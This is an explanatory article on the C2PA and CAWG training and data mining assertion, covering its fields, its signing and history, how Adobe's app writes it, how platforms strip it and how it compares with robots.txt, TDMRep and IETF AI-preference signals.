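# The C2PA and CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion

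## What the assertion says and where it came from

The training and data mining assertion is a short machine-readable statement inside a media file. A photographer, illustrator or publisher can use it to declare whether others may mine the file for data, train an AI model on it, or give it to an existing model as input. It is part of the file's Content Credentials, a format for signed information about where a piece of media came from and how it was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, publishes the technical specification for Content Credentials and wrote the first version of the assertion. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate body that writes additional statements for use with C2PA's format, took it over in early 2024. The assertion does not prevent anyone who can open the file from copying it into a training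 set.

### How a manifest ties a statement to a file

An assertion, the basic unit in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (version 2.0, January 2024), is one labelled statement about a file. It might hold a thumbnail, the make of the camera or a list of edits. Software called the "claim generator" lists the assertions in a single record, the claim, and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, for which C2PA's non-technical term is "Content Credential". A camera can embed a manifest in a JPEG as it takes the picture, and an editing program can later add another that refers to the first.

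A manifest can include assertions that C2PA didn't define. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) show a manifest in which the thumbnail, list of actions and list of ingredients follow C2PA's definitions, while the identity assertion and the training and data mining assertion follow CAWG's.

Two pieces of cryptography hold the package together. The first is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a run of bytes and that comes out different if even one byte changes. The second is a digital signature. In outline, the signing software does this:

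1. It hashes the bytes of the file, skipping the stretch where the manifest will sit, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. (The example in C2PA's version 1.3 skips 4,213 bytes starting at position 9,960.)
2. It stores that hash in the manifest as an assertion of its own, which C2PA calls a hard binding.
3. It lists all the assertions in the claim, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. An X.509 certificate, the type of certificate that websites also use, identifies the holder of the key.

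Anyone checking the file runs the steps backwards. If somebody changes "notAllowed" to "allowed" in the manifest, the altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if the forger also rewrites the claim, the signature fails. Pasting the whole manifest into a different photograph fails too, because the hard binding will not match the new pixels. Later software is not allowed to modify an assertion. It may redact one when the file becomes an ingredient in another work, but it must record the removal.

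An intact manifest is good evidence that the statement accompanied this exact file when the signer signed it, but it is no evidence that the person behind the statement owned the rights to the picture. C2PA acknowledges this limit in its guiding principles. It wants its specifications to establish whether assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with, but not to judge whether the information is good.

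Since version 2.0, the signer has been a device or software rather than a person, and the claim separates assertions the signer created from those it only gathered. A photographer's wishes about AI training, entered through a control such as Adobe's checkbox, fit more naturally among the gathered assertions. The signature confirms little beyond the fact that the statement was there when the program signed.

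### The fields

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), a draft of version 1.1 dated 22 July 2024, gives the fullest definition. The assertion is labelled `cawg.training-mining` and contains a map that pairs uses with answers. Four uses are predefined.

| Entry | The use it covers | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| `cawg.data_mining` | Extracting text or data from the file to find "patterns, trends, and correlations", including words that software reads out of an image | Counting shop names in street photographs |
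| `cawg.ai_inference` | Giving the file to a trained model as input, to get a result | Asking a model to caption the picture |
| `cawg.ai_training` | Training a non-generative model, such as a classifier or object detector | Teaching a model to spot bicycles |
| `cawg.ai_generative_training` | Training a model that could generate assets | Building an image generator |

The third entry, `ai_training`, covers only non-generative training, despite its general name. A developer who read "allowed" there as permission for all training would be wrong. The Working Group listed the two kinds of training separately because generative training makes it possible to create new assets from the training assets, while training an object detector does not.

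C2PA's version 1.3 gave the same reason, but with "derivative assets" where CAWG now has "new assets". In copyright law, a derivative work generally needs the original owner's permission, and the older wording could suggest that whatever an image generator produces is a derivative of its training pictures. CAWG's wording avoids that suggestion, whether or not that was the reason for the change.

The two kinds of training are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, generates nothing by itself, but developers have used it as a component of image generators. Going by the wording alone, training CLIP seems to count as `ai_training` rather than generative training. A photographer who refused generative training might well feel cheated by that classification.

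Each entry is set to "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". The value "constrained" means that permission comes with conditions, and that anyone who wants to use the file may wish to contact the rights holder, author or signer. Without further information, anyone reading the assertion must treat "constrained" as "notAllowed".

The further information can go in an optional text field. The Working Group suggests the name of a well-known licence such as Creative Commons, a link to a policy file, or free text. Its own example is a joke condition that the file "may only be mined on days whose names end in 'y'", which excludes no day of the week. A person can see that, but a crawler can't unless somebody has built it to interpret arbitrary English. The draft has no rule for software that finds a condition it cannot interpret. The prudent course is not to mine the file, so in practice "constrained"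 works as a refusal that invites the crawler's operator to get in touch.

The specification gives two names for that text field. The explanatory prose has `constraints_info`, while the schema, the formal description that programmers work from, has `constraint_info`. The mismatch was already in C2PA's version 1.3 of April 2023, and CAWG's draft of July 2024 carried it over. A tool that follows the prose will write a field that a tool following the schema won't read. There may be no error, because the field is optional and C2PA advises readers not to check assertions against the schema. Without the conditions, "constrained" is treated as a refusal by default. That favours a creator who wanted to restrict use, but it may thwart one who was trying to offer a licence.

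Software makers can also define custom keys for other uses. A custom key must follow C2PA's label syntax, so a company's key starts with its internet domain name in reverse, as in `com.litware`. CAWG reserves the prefix `cawg.` for itself. The schema doesn't restrict a custom key's value, so it need not be one of the three standard answers. A company could define a key for voice cloning, for example, but only readers who already knew about the key could use it.

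### A worked example

Take a photographer who is happy for researchers to train object detectors on her pictures, does not want them in an image generator, and has not thought about data mining. Her assertion would look like this:

```
"cawg.ai_training":            { "use": "allowed" },
"cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" }
```

A developer reading the file learns that whoever made the statement accepts training a bicycle detector on the picture but not an image generator. The refusal also covers a multimodal model that both classifies and produces pictures, because the test is whether the model could generate assets.

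The draft contains no rule for a missing entry. All four entries are optional in the schema, and the only default in the text is the one for "constrained". If someone refuses generative training but leaves out the data mining entry, one could argue that she would surely object to mining too, or that she permits it because she could have refused and didn't. The specification supports neither argument. The safest reading is that she has made no statement about mining, so whether it is allowed depends on the law or a licence, as it would if she had attached no assertion. The same goes for a missing `ai_inference` entry. To refuse mining, she has to add an entry for it.

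Her refusal of generative training raises a harder problem because the four uses overlap. Training a model, as ordinarily understood, is a way of finding patterns in data, so generative training might also count as data mining. If she had written "allowed" for mining and "notAllowed" for generative training, the two answers would conflict. Presumably the narrower entry should take precedence, since it would otherwise have little purpose, but the draft has no rule for this. C2PA's version 1.3 also did not rule out two training assertions with opposite answers in one manifest. It let a manifest hold several assertions of the same type, and although it limited some types to a single instance, this was not one of them.

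The developer also cannot tell from these two lines who the photographer is or whether she had the right to license the picture. The assertion has an optional field for metadata about itself, but no field for a rights holder's name.

### From C2PA to CAWG

C2PA released version 1.0 of its specification in December 2021. The list of standard assertions still had no entry for training or data mining in version 1.1, from September 2022. By version 1.3, in April 2023, the assertion had its own section, with the label `c2pa.training-mining` and the same four uses and three values as today. The version histories do not list the addition under either 1.2 (October 2022) or 1.3. C2PA seems more likely to have added it in 1.3, because 1.2 came only a month after 1.1 and its history lists only four small changes.

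Older documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source software for Content Credentials, calls this the C2PA "do not train" assertion, although it can also grant permission. In version 1.4, released in November 2023, the assertion and its four entries still had `c2pa.` labels.

C2PA removed the training and data mining assertion two months later, in version 2.0 (January 2024). It describes that version as a significant departure, because the specification no longer refers to people or organisations as actors, only to hardware and software. C2PA lists the assertion's removal among the consequences of that change. Version 2.0 also dropped the "endorsements" assertion, the fields that named people, and the whole section on verifiable credentials, a web standard for digital proofs of identity.

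The disappearance worried people working on opt-outs elsewhere. Laurent Le Meur of the publishing-technology organisation EDRLab asked where the assertion had gone on the mailing list of a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group on 1 March 2024. He warned that its absence could make people think C2PA had lost interest in the subject. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe replied the same day that "we" had moved it to a new group focused on identity, authorship and ownership. "Everything remains the same technically," Rosenthol (2024) wrote. A few days later he added that C2PA wanted to encourage other groups to build extensions in this way, and that the PDF Association was working on one too.

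The new group was the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), led by Eric Scouten, also of Adobe. In a scope document for the project, CAWG undertook to republish the assertion as its own version 1.0 and to keep it in line with the current C2PA specification. Rosenthol's assurance was right about the structure but less so about the labels. Because CAWG is not part of C2PA, it could not use the `c2pa.` prefix, so `c2pa.training-mining` became `cawg.training-mining`, and each of the four entries changed in the same way. Software has to match these labels exactly, so a program that searches only for the old label will miss every file that uses the new one.

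*Writing assertions and actions*, part of the Content Authenticity Initiative's current developer documentation, lists the old `c2pa.` entries as replaced by CAWG's. Nobody can alter an assertion after signing, so a picture signed under version 1.4 will keep its `c2pa.` labels for as long as the manifest survives, and a careful reader has to look for both the old labels and CAWG's.

In its July 2024 draft, CAWG told implementers to stay with version 1.0 and promised an update late that year. By the middle of 2025, CAWG had become a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body for digital identity standards, and version 1.1 of its three specifications was out. According to the foundation's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG*, the main addition was a service that links a creator's various online identities, which had nothing to do with training permissions.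 Version 1.3 was approved in the summer of 2026. The foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026) describes changes that also concern identity. The group removed some fields for countersigners and revised the status codes for certificates. Since joining the foundation, CAWG has put most of its visible effort into identity and rather little into AI permissions.

### Why C2PA calls such permissions out of scope

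The split still causes confusion. In January 2026, after an EU consultation had referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", C2PA (2026) clarified that its specification contains no standard assertion for text and data mining or for digital rights management, the technology that locks files against unauthorised use. It stated that such technologies are "not in scope", but that third parties may extend the specification to meet needs the core does not address.

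All of this is accurate for the current specification, but it could mislead readers. Content Credentials can carry a training permission, although C2PA disclaims responsibility for defining one. The clarification also omits the 2023 versions that contained such an assertion, which are presumably the source of the phrase in the consultation.

C2PA gave no reason for the boundary in its statement. The best explanation is probably the January 2024 change, when C2PA decided that only hardware and software could appear as actors in its specification. Permission to train on a work comes from a person or company with rights in it. A camera has no such rights, so the specification no longer included an actor that could grant or refuse permission. Records of edits still fit the specification because an editing program can report what it did to a file.

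C2PA may also be acting out of institutional caution. Its mention of rights management alongside this suggests that it wants to keep its provenance format out of disputes over who may use what. It still maintains ties with CAWG. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers anyone who wants to express human or organisational provenance to CAWG's specifications. That advice concerns identity, so it is weak evidence that C2PA endorses the training assertion.

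### A wider set of consent assertions

Some CAWG members think the assertion is too narrow. One of them, Erik Passoja, drafted a proposal to expand it into a family of consent assertions covering what others may do with a work, who may do it, under what conditions, and what the creator rules out. Each assertion would be a simple flag or a choice from a fixed list, small enough to store in the file, with a link to an online registry for the detailed terms. The proposal is meant for performers and musicians as much as for photographers. It responds partly to the complaint that the present assertion offers only a binary choice. The assertion technically has three values, but the complaint is fair given how "constrained" behaves without further information.

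In June 2026 the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #62* (2026) reported that CAWG's Consent Task Force had published version 0.21 of a consent assertion specification. It also describes a long argument over the word "creator", particularly over whether an organisation can be the creator of a commercial work. By August the group had set up a separate task force for definitions, led by Passoja, and had split the term into "content creator" and "asset creator".

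## How the signal is written, lost and read

The easiest way for a photographer to attach a refusal of AI training to a picture is probably Adobe's Content Authenticity app, which is a free website. Adobe (2024) announced it in October 2024 and opened it as a public beta in April 2025. The photographer uploads the picture, ticks a box and downloads a signed copy. Whether an AI developer sees the refusal depends on the websites that handle the copy and on the developer's software.

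### Writing the preference

The text beside the box is "I request that generative AI models not train on or use my content." Adobe's *Behind the design*, an interview with the app's lead designer, Pia Blumenthal, shows the setting labelled "experimental". One tick covers both training and use. By "use", Adobe means giving the picture to an image generator to steer its output. Adobe's help page for the setting, *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference* (2025), gives copying a picture's style or structure as examples.

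The photographer has to include a verified name or at least one connected social media account before she can tick the box. LinkedIn can confirm her legal name. If she works under a different name, or would rather not publish her own, she can connect an account on a site such as Instagram or Behance by logging in to show that she controls it.

The app accepts up to 50 files at a time, each a JPG or PNG of no more than 20MB, according to Adobe (2025). The 2024 announcement had promised audio and video as well.

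Adobe doesn't document which label or entries the app writes. The natural translation into CAWG's vocabulary would be "notAllowed" for both `cawg.ai_generative_training` and `cawg.ai_inference`. If the app writes only those two entries, the photographer has said nothing about data mining or training a classifier. She can check by opening the signed file in C2PA Tool, a free command-line program from the Content Authenticity Initiative that displays a manifest's contents.

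Adobe's box can only refuse. Someone who welcomes object detectors but not image generators, like the photographer in the earlier worked example, can't express that in the app. She could do it with C2PA Tool, which can write manifests as well as read them. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using C2PA Tool* gives the form of the command. She would put her two entries in a text file, here `wishes.json`, and run:

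```
c2patool street.jpg -m wishes.json -o street_signed.jpg
```

The Content Authenticity Initiative also publishes libraries that software companies can use to build the same function into their products, along with a sample assertion to copy. The sample disallows inference and both kinds of training, and sets data mining to "constrained" with a contact address. The address is in a field named `constraint_info`, but the list of values above the sample has the name as `constraints_info`. The instructions for programmers therefore repeat the mismatch in the specification.

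Photoshop and Lightroom can write Content Credentials, but neither seems to offer the training preference. A Lightroom user asked for it in August 2025, in a forum post titled *Marking your photos as not to be used for AI training* (2025), and suggested putting it in the export dialog. In June 2026 the request was still open for voting, and Adobe had not replied. Adobe plans to make the web app a hub for credentials settings across its programs, so the option may still be added.

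Adobe's programs now attach C2PA metadata automatically when someone creates or edits a picture with certain generative AI tools, because new transparency laws in California and the EU require it. Adobe says this metadata may include the application, the AI model, the date, an identifier, and whether AI made all or part of the picture. Adobe's list doesn't include a training preference, so manifests will probably become common much faster than the assertion.

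### What the signature proves

An intact manifest shows who signed the photographer's picture and that the file has not changed since. With a web app like Adobe's, the certificate identifies the company that runs the app, not the photographer. Even the company may not be vouching for her refusal to allow training, because the Content Authenticity Initiative's software by default classes a training assertion as a "gathered" assertion, which readers should not attribute to the signer.

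The photographer's name is backed by the separate identity check, which can establish who she is or which account she controls, but not that she took the picture. Mitchell Clark of the photography site DPReview pointed this out in *Adobe's Content Authenticity enters public beta, but with some flaws* (2025). A user only has to upload a file and tick a box promising that it is theirs, and nobody verifies the promise. Clark also complained that Adobe's inspection tool made such a picture look as credible as one whose credentials came from the camera at the moment of capture. Camera credentials are better evidence of how a picture was made, but they don't settle who owns it either, because a staff photographer's employer may own the rights.

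CAWG's identity assertion can tie a name to a permission more closely. It contains a list of other assertions in the same manifest, with a hash of each, and a named person (or a service vouching for that person) signs the list. If the training assertion is on the list, a developer can tell who endorsed the refusal. The sample in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* lists only the hash of the picture's data. A programmer who copied it unchanged would link the name to the picture but not to the permission.

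None of this stops a stranger from downloading somebody else's photograph and signing it. In Adobe's app the stranger could only add a refusal, and a developer who honoured it would lose one picture. With C2PA Tool the stranger could write "allowed", and a developer who relied on that might train on a work without its owner's permission. It seems sensible to accept a refusal on little evidence and to ask for stronger evidence, such as a contract with a known licensor, before relying on a permission.

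### How files lose their manifests

Suppose the photographer now posts her signed picture online. Many platforms publish a smaller, compressed copy and leave out the metadata, including the manifest. They do this partly to save bandwidth and partly for privacy, since a photo's metadata can include where it was taken.

Spawning, a company that collects creators' AI opt-outs, checked two platforms, X and Pinterest, and found that both removed the manifest. Its post reporting this, *One Size Does Not Fit All*, is undated but was written before the EU's AI Act took effect, so either platform may have changed since. While researching *C2PA Investigations* (2025), the software developer Tim Bray had great trouble finding even one ordinary online photo with Content Credentials. His explanation was that nearly every online photo passes through social media or professional publishing software, and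 that both routinely strip metadata.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, runs a monthly crawl of news publishers called Metawatch. IPTC's *About Metawatch* reports that 89.3% of the pictures sampled in September 2026 had no embedded metadata. The comparable figure in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG was 80%. These figures cover all embedded metadata, of which Content Credentials are a tiny part, and it is hard to tell from the published file alone whether somebody removed the metadata or never added any.

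Publishers can keep metadata in their images if they want to. IMATAG found credit information on none of USA Today's images in 2019, whereas IPTC found it on 95% of those it sampled in 2026. The Washington Post's share fell from 31% to zero. Over four crawls in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

Re-encoding can also invalidate a manifest without removing it. If a content delivery network (a service that stores and serves copies of a site's files) recompresses a picture but keeps the manifest, the bytes no longer match the signed hash. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports one such case in July 2026, among only 15 manifests in 6,845 images. Another manifest had an expired certificate, and the remaining 13 were valid. A strict program would reject the altered file's credentials altogether. That seems the wrong response to a training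 refusal, because recompression is routine on the web and is no evidence that the creator changed her mind.

By November the share of images with a manifest had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). In the same crawl, IPTC found manifests on four of the five pictures sampled from its own website, and all four failed validation. It classified the failures as "other", so the cause is unclear.

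A screenshot loses the manifest because the phone or computer makes a new file from the pixels on the screen, and the manifest is not stored in those pixels.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and changes of mind

Adobe tries to get around stripping with what it calls durable Content Credentials. It keeps a second copy of the credentials in a public online store and connects the picture to that copy with an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that encodes a link to the stored record. The fingerprint is a value computed from what the picture looks like, so unlike the hash in the manifest, it should stay nearly the same after compression or resizing. Anyone who finds a stripped copy can use either one to retrieve the original manifest from Adobe's store.

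Adobe says this works even on a screenshot, but its announcement doesn't include figures for how often recovery succeeds or a fingerprint matches the wrong picture. A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one in an intact file, because it contains a hash of the original bytes, which a screenshot won't match. The developer has to trust that the lookup found the right record.

The developer also has to do the lookup. A crawler that reads only embedded metadata will find nothing in a stripped copy, even if Adobe has stored a record. The training dataset LAION-5B lists more than five billion images, and running a watermark detector and a database query on each would take considerable work. A photographer who signs with C2PA Tool alone doesn't get Adobe's watermark or an entry in its store.

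Embedded permissions are also hard to change once a file has been shared. Suppose the photographer posts her picture unmarked and decides a year later to refuse training. She can sign the picture and post it again, but the copies people have already saved still carry no refusal. Withdrawing a refusal is no easier, because Adobe doesn't allow anyone to edit credentials after applying them. She would have to issue a new file while the old one kept circulating.

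A fingerprint could, in principle, help with the late refusal. The old copy looks the same as the new one, so a lookup might lead from the unmarked file to the refusal. A watermark couldn't do this, because the old copy doesn't have one.

A lookup helps only if the developer keeps checking. The documentation for Spawning's software for AI developers notes that a static dataset doesn't reflect later changes in consent, so a creator who had no objection when the dataset was compiled may have one by the time of training. The software is meant to let developers check again before they train. A new statement in a file won't undo training that has already used the work.

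### Who reads it

To read the assertion, a developer has to download the file, find the manifest and look for the right labels. Spawning considers the download a drawback because the website pays to deliver a picture that the developer may then discard. If the developer's software shrinks pictures to a standard size before checking for manifests, it may strip them, as a social network would.

Adobe reads the preference in two of its products. If someone uploads a marked picture as a style or structure reference to Firefly, Adobe's family of generative models, Firefly blocks it and displays a message that the picture's Content Credentials rule out generative AI features. The "Generate Similar" tool is also unavailable for marked pictures. These checks apply to using a picture as input, not to training on it.

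Adobe trains Firefly on images from Adobe Stock, its marketplace for licensed pictures, so it rejects Stock uploads that are marked to refuse AI training. This protects the photographer's wishes, but she can't refuse AI training through the app and also sell the same file on Stock.

Firefly's check is easier when the manifest is intact, and a user may well upload the original file with its manifest. If the user uploads a screenshot instead, Firefly would have to look for the watermark, and Adobe doesn't say whether it does.

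Adobe's help page names only one outside supporter, Spawning. Spawning's main product was the Do Not Train Registry, a central list of works that creators wanted kept out of AI training. According to Spawning's website in April 2025, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had agreed to honour the registry. A preference set in Adobe's app might therefore have influenced developers through Spawning, even if they never read a manifest themselves.

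It isn't clear that this ever worked. Adobe announced in October 2024 that Spawning had committed to recognising the preference. Six months later, Clark found that Adobe's documentation still described Spawning as working on it. By September 2025 the help page listed Spawning as supporting the preference, but gave no details. Spawning had written in a post that C2PA manifests were "on the roadmap" for Data Diligence, its package for checking opt-outs. The catalogue entry *Spawning Data Diligence* dates the package's latest release to 9 October 2024, the day after Adobe's announcement. Either that release already handled manifests, or the published package still lacks the feature.

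Spawning's services have since declined. In January 2026 the European think tank Open Future wrote in its response to an EU consultation on opt-outs, *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), that nobody appeared to be actively maintaining the registry and that Spawning's tools for it were no longer publicly available. A catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, described the public site as under maintenance in April 2026. Open Future gave the same account of ai.txt, Spawning's proposed file for stating AI permissions across a whole website. IPTC's */ai.txt* found the file at only four of 502 news publishers in July. Adobe's help page still named Spawning as a supporter in November 2026.

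No other AI developer appears to have said publicly that it reads the assertion. When Adobe announced the app, KSL's *Adobe to offer free app to help with creator attribution* reported that no large AI company had agreed to abide by the system. Clark asked OpenAI about it in April 2025, and the company had nothing to share. OpenAI probably has the technology to read the assertion, since it signs Content Credentials itself. Its certificate was on six of the 15 manifests that IPTC found in July 2026, more than any other company's. A developer could read the assertion without announcing it, but a photographer would have no way of knowing.

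### How many publishers use it

The only count of the assertion's use seems to be IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*. In July 2026, it listed one of 502 publishers as having the assertion in its images. That publisher was IPTC itself, with four pictures.

For each publisher, the crawler takes up to 20 recent articles and examines only the lead image of each. The list consists mostly of news organisations, so the count is little help in judging illustrators' portfolios, stock libraries or social media. Adobe designed its app for individual creators more than for newsrooms. The crawler also examines only what is embedded in the file, so it would miss credentials that survive only in Adobe's online store.

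The crawler described in IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* looks only for the label `cawg.training-mining`, so it would not count a picture with the older `c2pa.training-mining` label. It counts the assertion regardless of which uses the assertion allows, so it would include a publisher that allowed every use.

The result is largely due to the scarcity of manifests. Outside IPTC's own site, the July crawl found only 11, some of them on pictures signed by OpenAI, where one wouldn't expect a refusal of AI training. The count therefore can't show whether publishers who use Content Credentials have considered the assertion and decided against it. It also isn't evidence that publishers accept AI training. In IPTC's figures, 38.1% of publishers blocked OpenAI's crawler GPTBot in robots.txt, a website's file of instructions for crawlers.

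## How it differs from other opt-out signals

Most opt-out signals are either location-based or asset-based. Location-based signals apply to the address where a crawler finds a file. One example is robots.txt, which covers everything at a web address, including pictures whose creators have no say over its contents. Asset-based signals are tied to the file itself, through embedded metadata or an identifier computed from the content. The assertion is asset-based and covers one picture wherever it goes, as long as the manifest stays with it.

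| Signal | Tied to | Who can set it | Uses it distinguishes | After someone copies the picture elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assertion | The file, in a signed manifest | Anyone with signing software | Data mining, inference, generative training, other training | Survives unless a platform strips it |
| IPTC and PLUS property | The file, in unsigned metadata | Anyone with a metadata editor | Mining, AI training, generative training, search indexing | Survives unless a platform strips it |
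| JPEG Trust | The file, in a signed manifest | Anyone with signing software | Depends on the rights statement in the manifest | Survives unless a platform strips it |
| TDM·AI | An identifier computed from the content | Anyone who registers a declaration | Mainly TDM as a whole | Survives, if the developer looks it up |
| robots.txt | The web address | The site's operator | None, only which crawler may fetch what | Lost |
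| TDMRep | The web address, or an EPUB or PDF file | The site's operator or the publisher | TDM as a whole, with details in a linked policy | Lost for pictures |
| IETF AI Preferences drafts | The web address | The site's operator | Generative training, search | Lost |

### Signals in the file

The assertion most closely resembles the Data Mining property, which IPTC created with the PLUS Coalition, a group that standardises image licensing terms. The property is stored in a picture's ordinary metadata, with the caption and credit line, and takes one value from a fixed list. The values include "unspecified", "allowed", "prohibited" and prohibited except for search engine indexing. Others prohibit only AI training, or only generative AI training. In the forum discussion of *EIP-7517*, a proposal to record AI permissions on the Ethereum blockchain, one participant judged that C2PA's version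 of the assertion had a richer list of uses, while IPTC's property had a richer list of permissions.

A photographer can therefore refuse image generators with either signal. With IPTC's property she can't also allow object detectors, because the field holds only one value. The property also has no value for inference. Its search exception is an advantage, though, because CAWG has no entry for search. Someone who refuses data mining with CAWG's assertion can't make clear that she still wants search engines to index her picture.

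The property is unsigned, so anyone can change "prohibited" to "allowed" without leaving a trace. It also has no signature for recompression to invalidate. The missing signature matters when the value is "allowed", but hardly when it is "prohibited".

JPEG Trust is an international standard from the committee behind the JPEG format. It builds on C2PA's signed manifests and adds a way for organisations to specify what they require of a file before relying on it. For example, a stock library might require an intact signature and a statement of rights. JPEG Trust is another use of the manifests that carry the assertion, more than a rival to it.

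TDM·AI, a protocol for TDM opt-outs under EU copyright law, needs nothing inside the file. The rightsholder computes an International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a fingerprint derived from the work, and registers a declaration under that code. A developer who holds a copy computes its code and looks for a match. An EU-commissioned study, described in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, found that such fingerprints stay stable when someone renames a file, converts its format or makes a near-identical copy. TDM·AI therefore has the same advantages as Adobe's fingerprint, and the same drawback that developers must look up every file.

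### Signals on the website

Each group of rules in robots.txt normally starts with a crawler's name, so an operator who wants to keep AI companies out has to know their crawlers' names. Among the news publishers that IPTC crawls, 41.3% block CCBot, the crawler of the web archive Common Crawl, and 38.5% block ByteDance's Bytespider. The operator makes that choice for everyone whose work is on the site. An illustrator can't edit the robots.txt of a magazine that publishes her drawings. OpenAI, which says it pioneered the use of robots.txt as an AI opt-out, called it "an incomplete solution" for this reason in a 2024 position paper.

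A W3C community group designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) around the EU's 2019 copyright directive. A site sends `tdm-reservation: 1` along with a page, or puts the same statement in the page's HTML or in a file on the server, and can add a link to a machine-readable policy. Since 2024 publishers have been able to embed the signal in EPUB and PDF files, which makes it asset-based for books but not for photographs. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, a set of slides from November 2025, says the signal means "rights reserved" and not "no", so a developer can still ask for a licence, but acknowledges that people see it as all or nothing.

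The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI Preferences that is trying to agree on a more detailed vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two categories, AI model training and search, and a site can allow or disallow each one. If it does neither, the preference is "unknown". The August 2026 draft carries a warning that the text does not reflect consensus in the group.

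A companion draft, Illyes and Thomson (2025), *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, covers how a site would send these preferences. The operator would add a line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to robots.txt or to the server's response. This line would control how content is used after it is fetched, while Allow and Disallow would still control fetching. Illyes and Thomson expected embedded preferences to work well too, but left them undefined because each file format might need its own method.

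### The training preference of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour one shared training preference in robots.txt. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, told the working group the same day that Anthropic had started building support. The operator writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts a "policy token" where the crawler's name would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

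```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This opts the whole site out of AI training, except for the press kit, but it doesn't stop a crawler from fetching the pages. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) explains that a group addressed to all crawlers (`User-Agent: *`) doesn't count as a training preference, and that a site without the new group hasn't stated one.

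The working group's `Content-Usage` line could serve the same purpose, but Google's current software discards robots.txt lines that it doesn't recognise. Kelley's version uses only existing line types, so many current crawlers could read it sooner.

The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and people submit more than 1,000 a year (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The working group has adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts but hadn't yet considered Kelley's draft, which expires on 3 May 2027. Cooper thinks Kelley's draft may still become the de facto standard because of the size of the companies behind it.

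Microsoft has promised to honour the preference from 1 February 2027, and Google aims for early 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months", alongside its existing crawler controls. Kelley gave no date for Anthropic. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that by 10 November Anthropic was rolling out support, Meta had not committed and the IETF had not approved the draft.

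The same lines will also have different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat them as a refusal of Google-Extended, its existing AI control, unless the site sets that control separately (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). Google-Extended also covers grounding, which means giving web pages to a model while it answers a question, so a site that refuses training could disappear from Gemini's grounded answers too. Microsoft will have a separate grounding preference, so a publisher can refuse training and still let Copilot cite its articles (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*).

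Some publishers' representatives were critical. Alex Springer of the standards coalition SPUR objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. Strictly speaking, a publisher that says nothing has stated no preference, but a company that trains on everything nobody has refused will treat silence as permission. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the token "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. This gap is serious because a developer who gets a picture from a third party may never check the robots.txt of the site it came from.

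The low share of robots.txt requests in Abu-Fadel's report looks worse for the companies than it is. Their crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to a thousand a day for each property, and a crawler may reuse its copy of the file for 24 hours.

### Where the vocabularies fail to line up

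A developer who wanted to read all these signals would have to translate between them. CAWG's entry for generative training matches the IETF's training category fairly well. CAWG's entry applies to models that could generate assets, whereas the IETF draft covers changing the learned parameters of a model "used to generate synthetic content". The IETF wording would arguably cover CLIP once somebody builds it into an image generator, but CAWG's may not. The other three CAWG entries have no matching IETF category, so a translated preference would be "unknown".

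Data mining is harder to translate between TDMRep and CAWG. TDMRep uses the EU directive's broad definition of TDM, and its designers treat AI training as one purpose of mining. A sample policy in the W3C slides permits mining for any purpose except AI training. CAWG's data mining entry borrows the directive's wording, but CAWG lists training separately. If a photographer sets only `cawg.data_mining` to "notAllowed", she has refused training if the developer applies the EU definition, but arguably hasn't addressed it if the developer applies CAWG's. She can avoid this ambiguity by filling in all four entries.

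The AI Preferences group has been divided over inference. In an October 2025 update, the IETF argued that preferences should concern purposes, because letting publishers choose which tools a programmer may use isn't very useful now that AI is part of search, translation and accessibility software. Cooper reported a year later that the group had nearly settled training and mostly agreed on search, but that talks about a category for inference or grounding remained contentious. CAWG's inference entry shows the difficulty because it covers giving the file to any trained model. A photographer who refuses inference to keep her style out of image generators also refuses a program that describes her picture to a blind reader.

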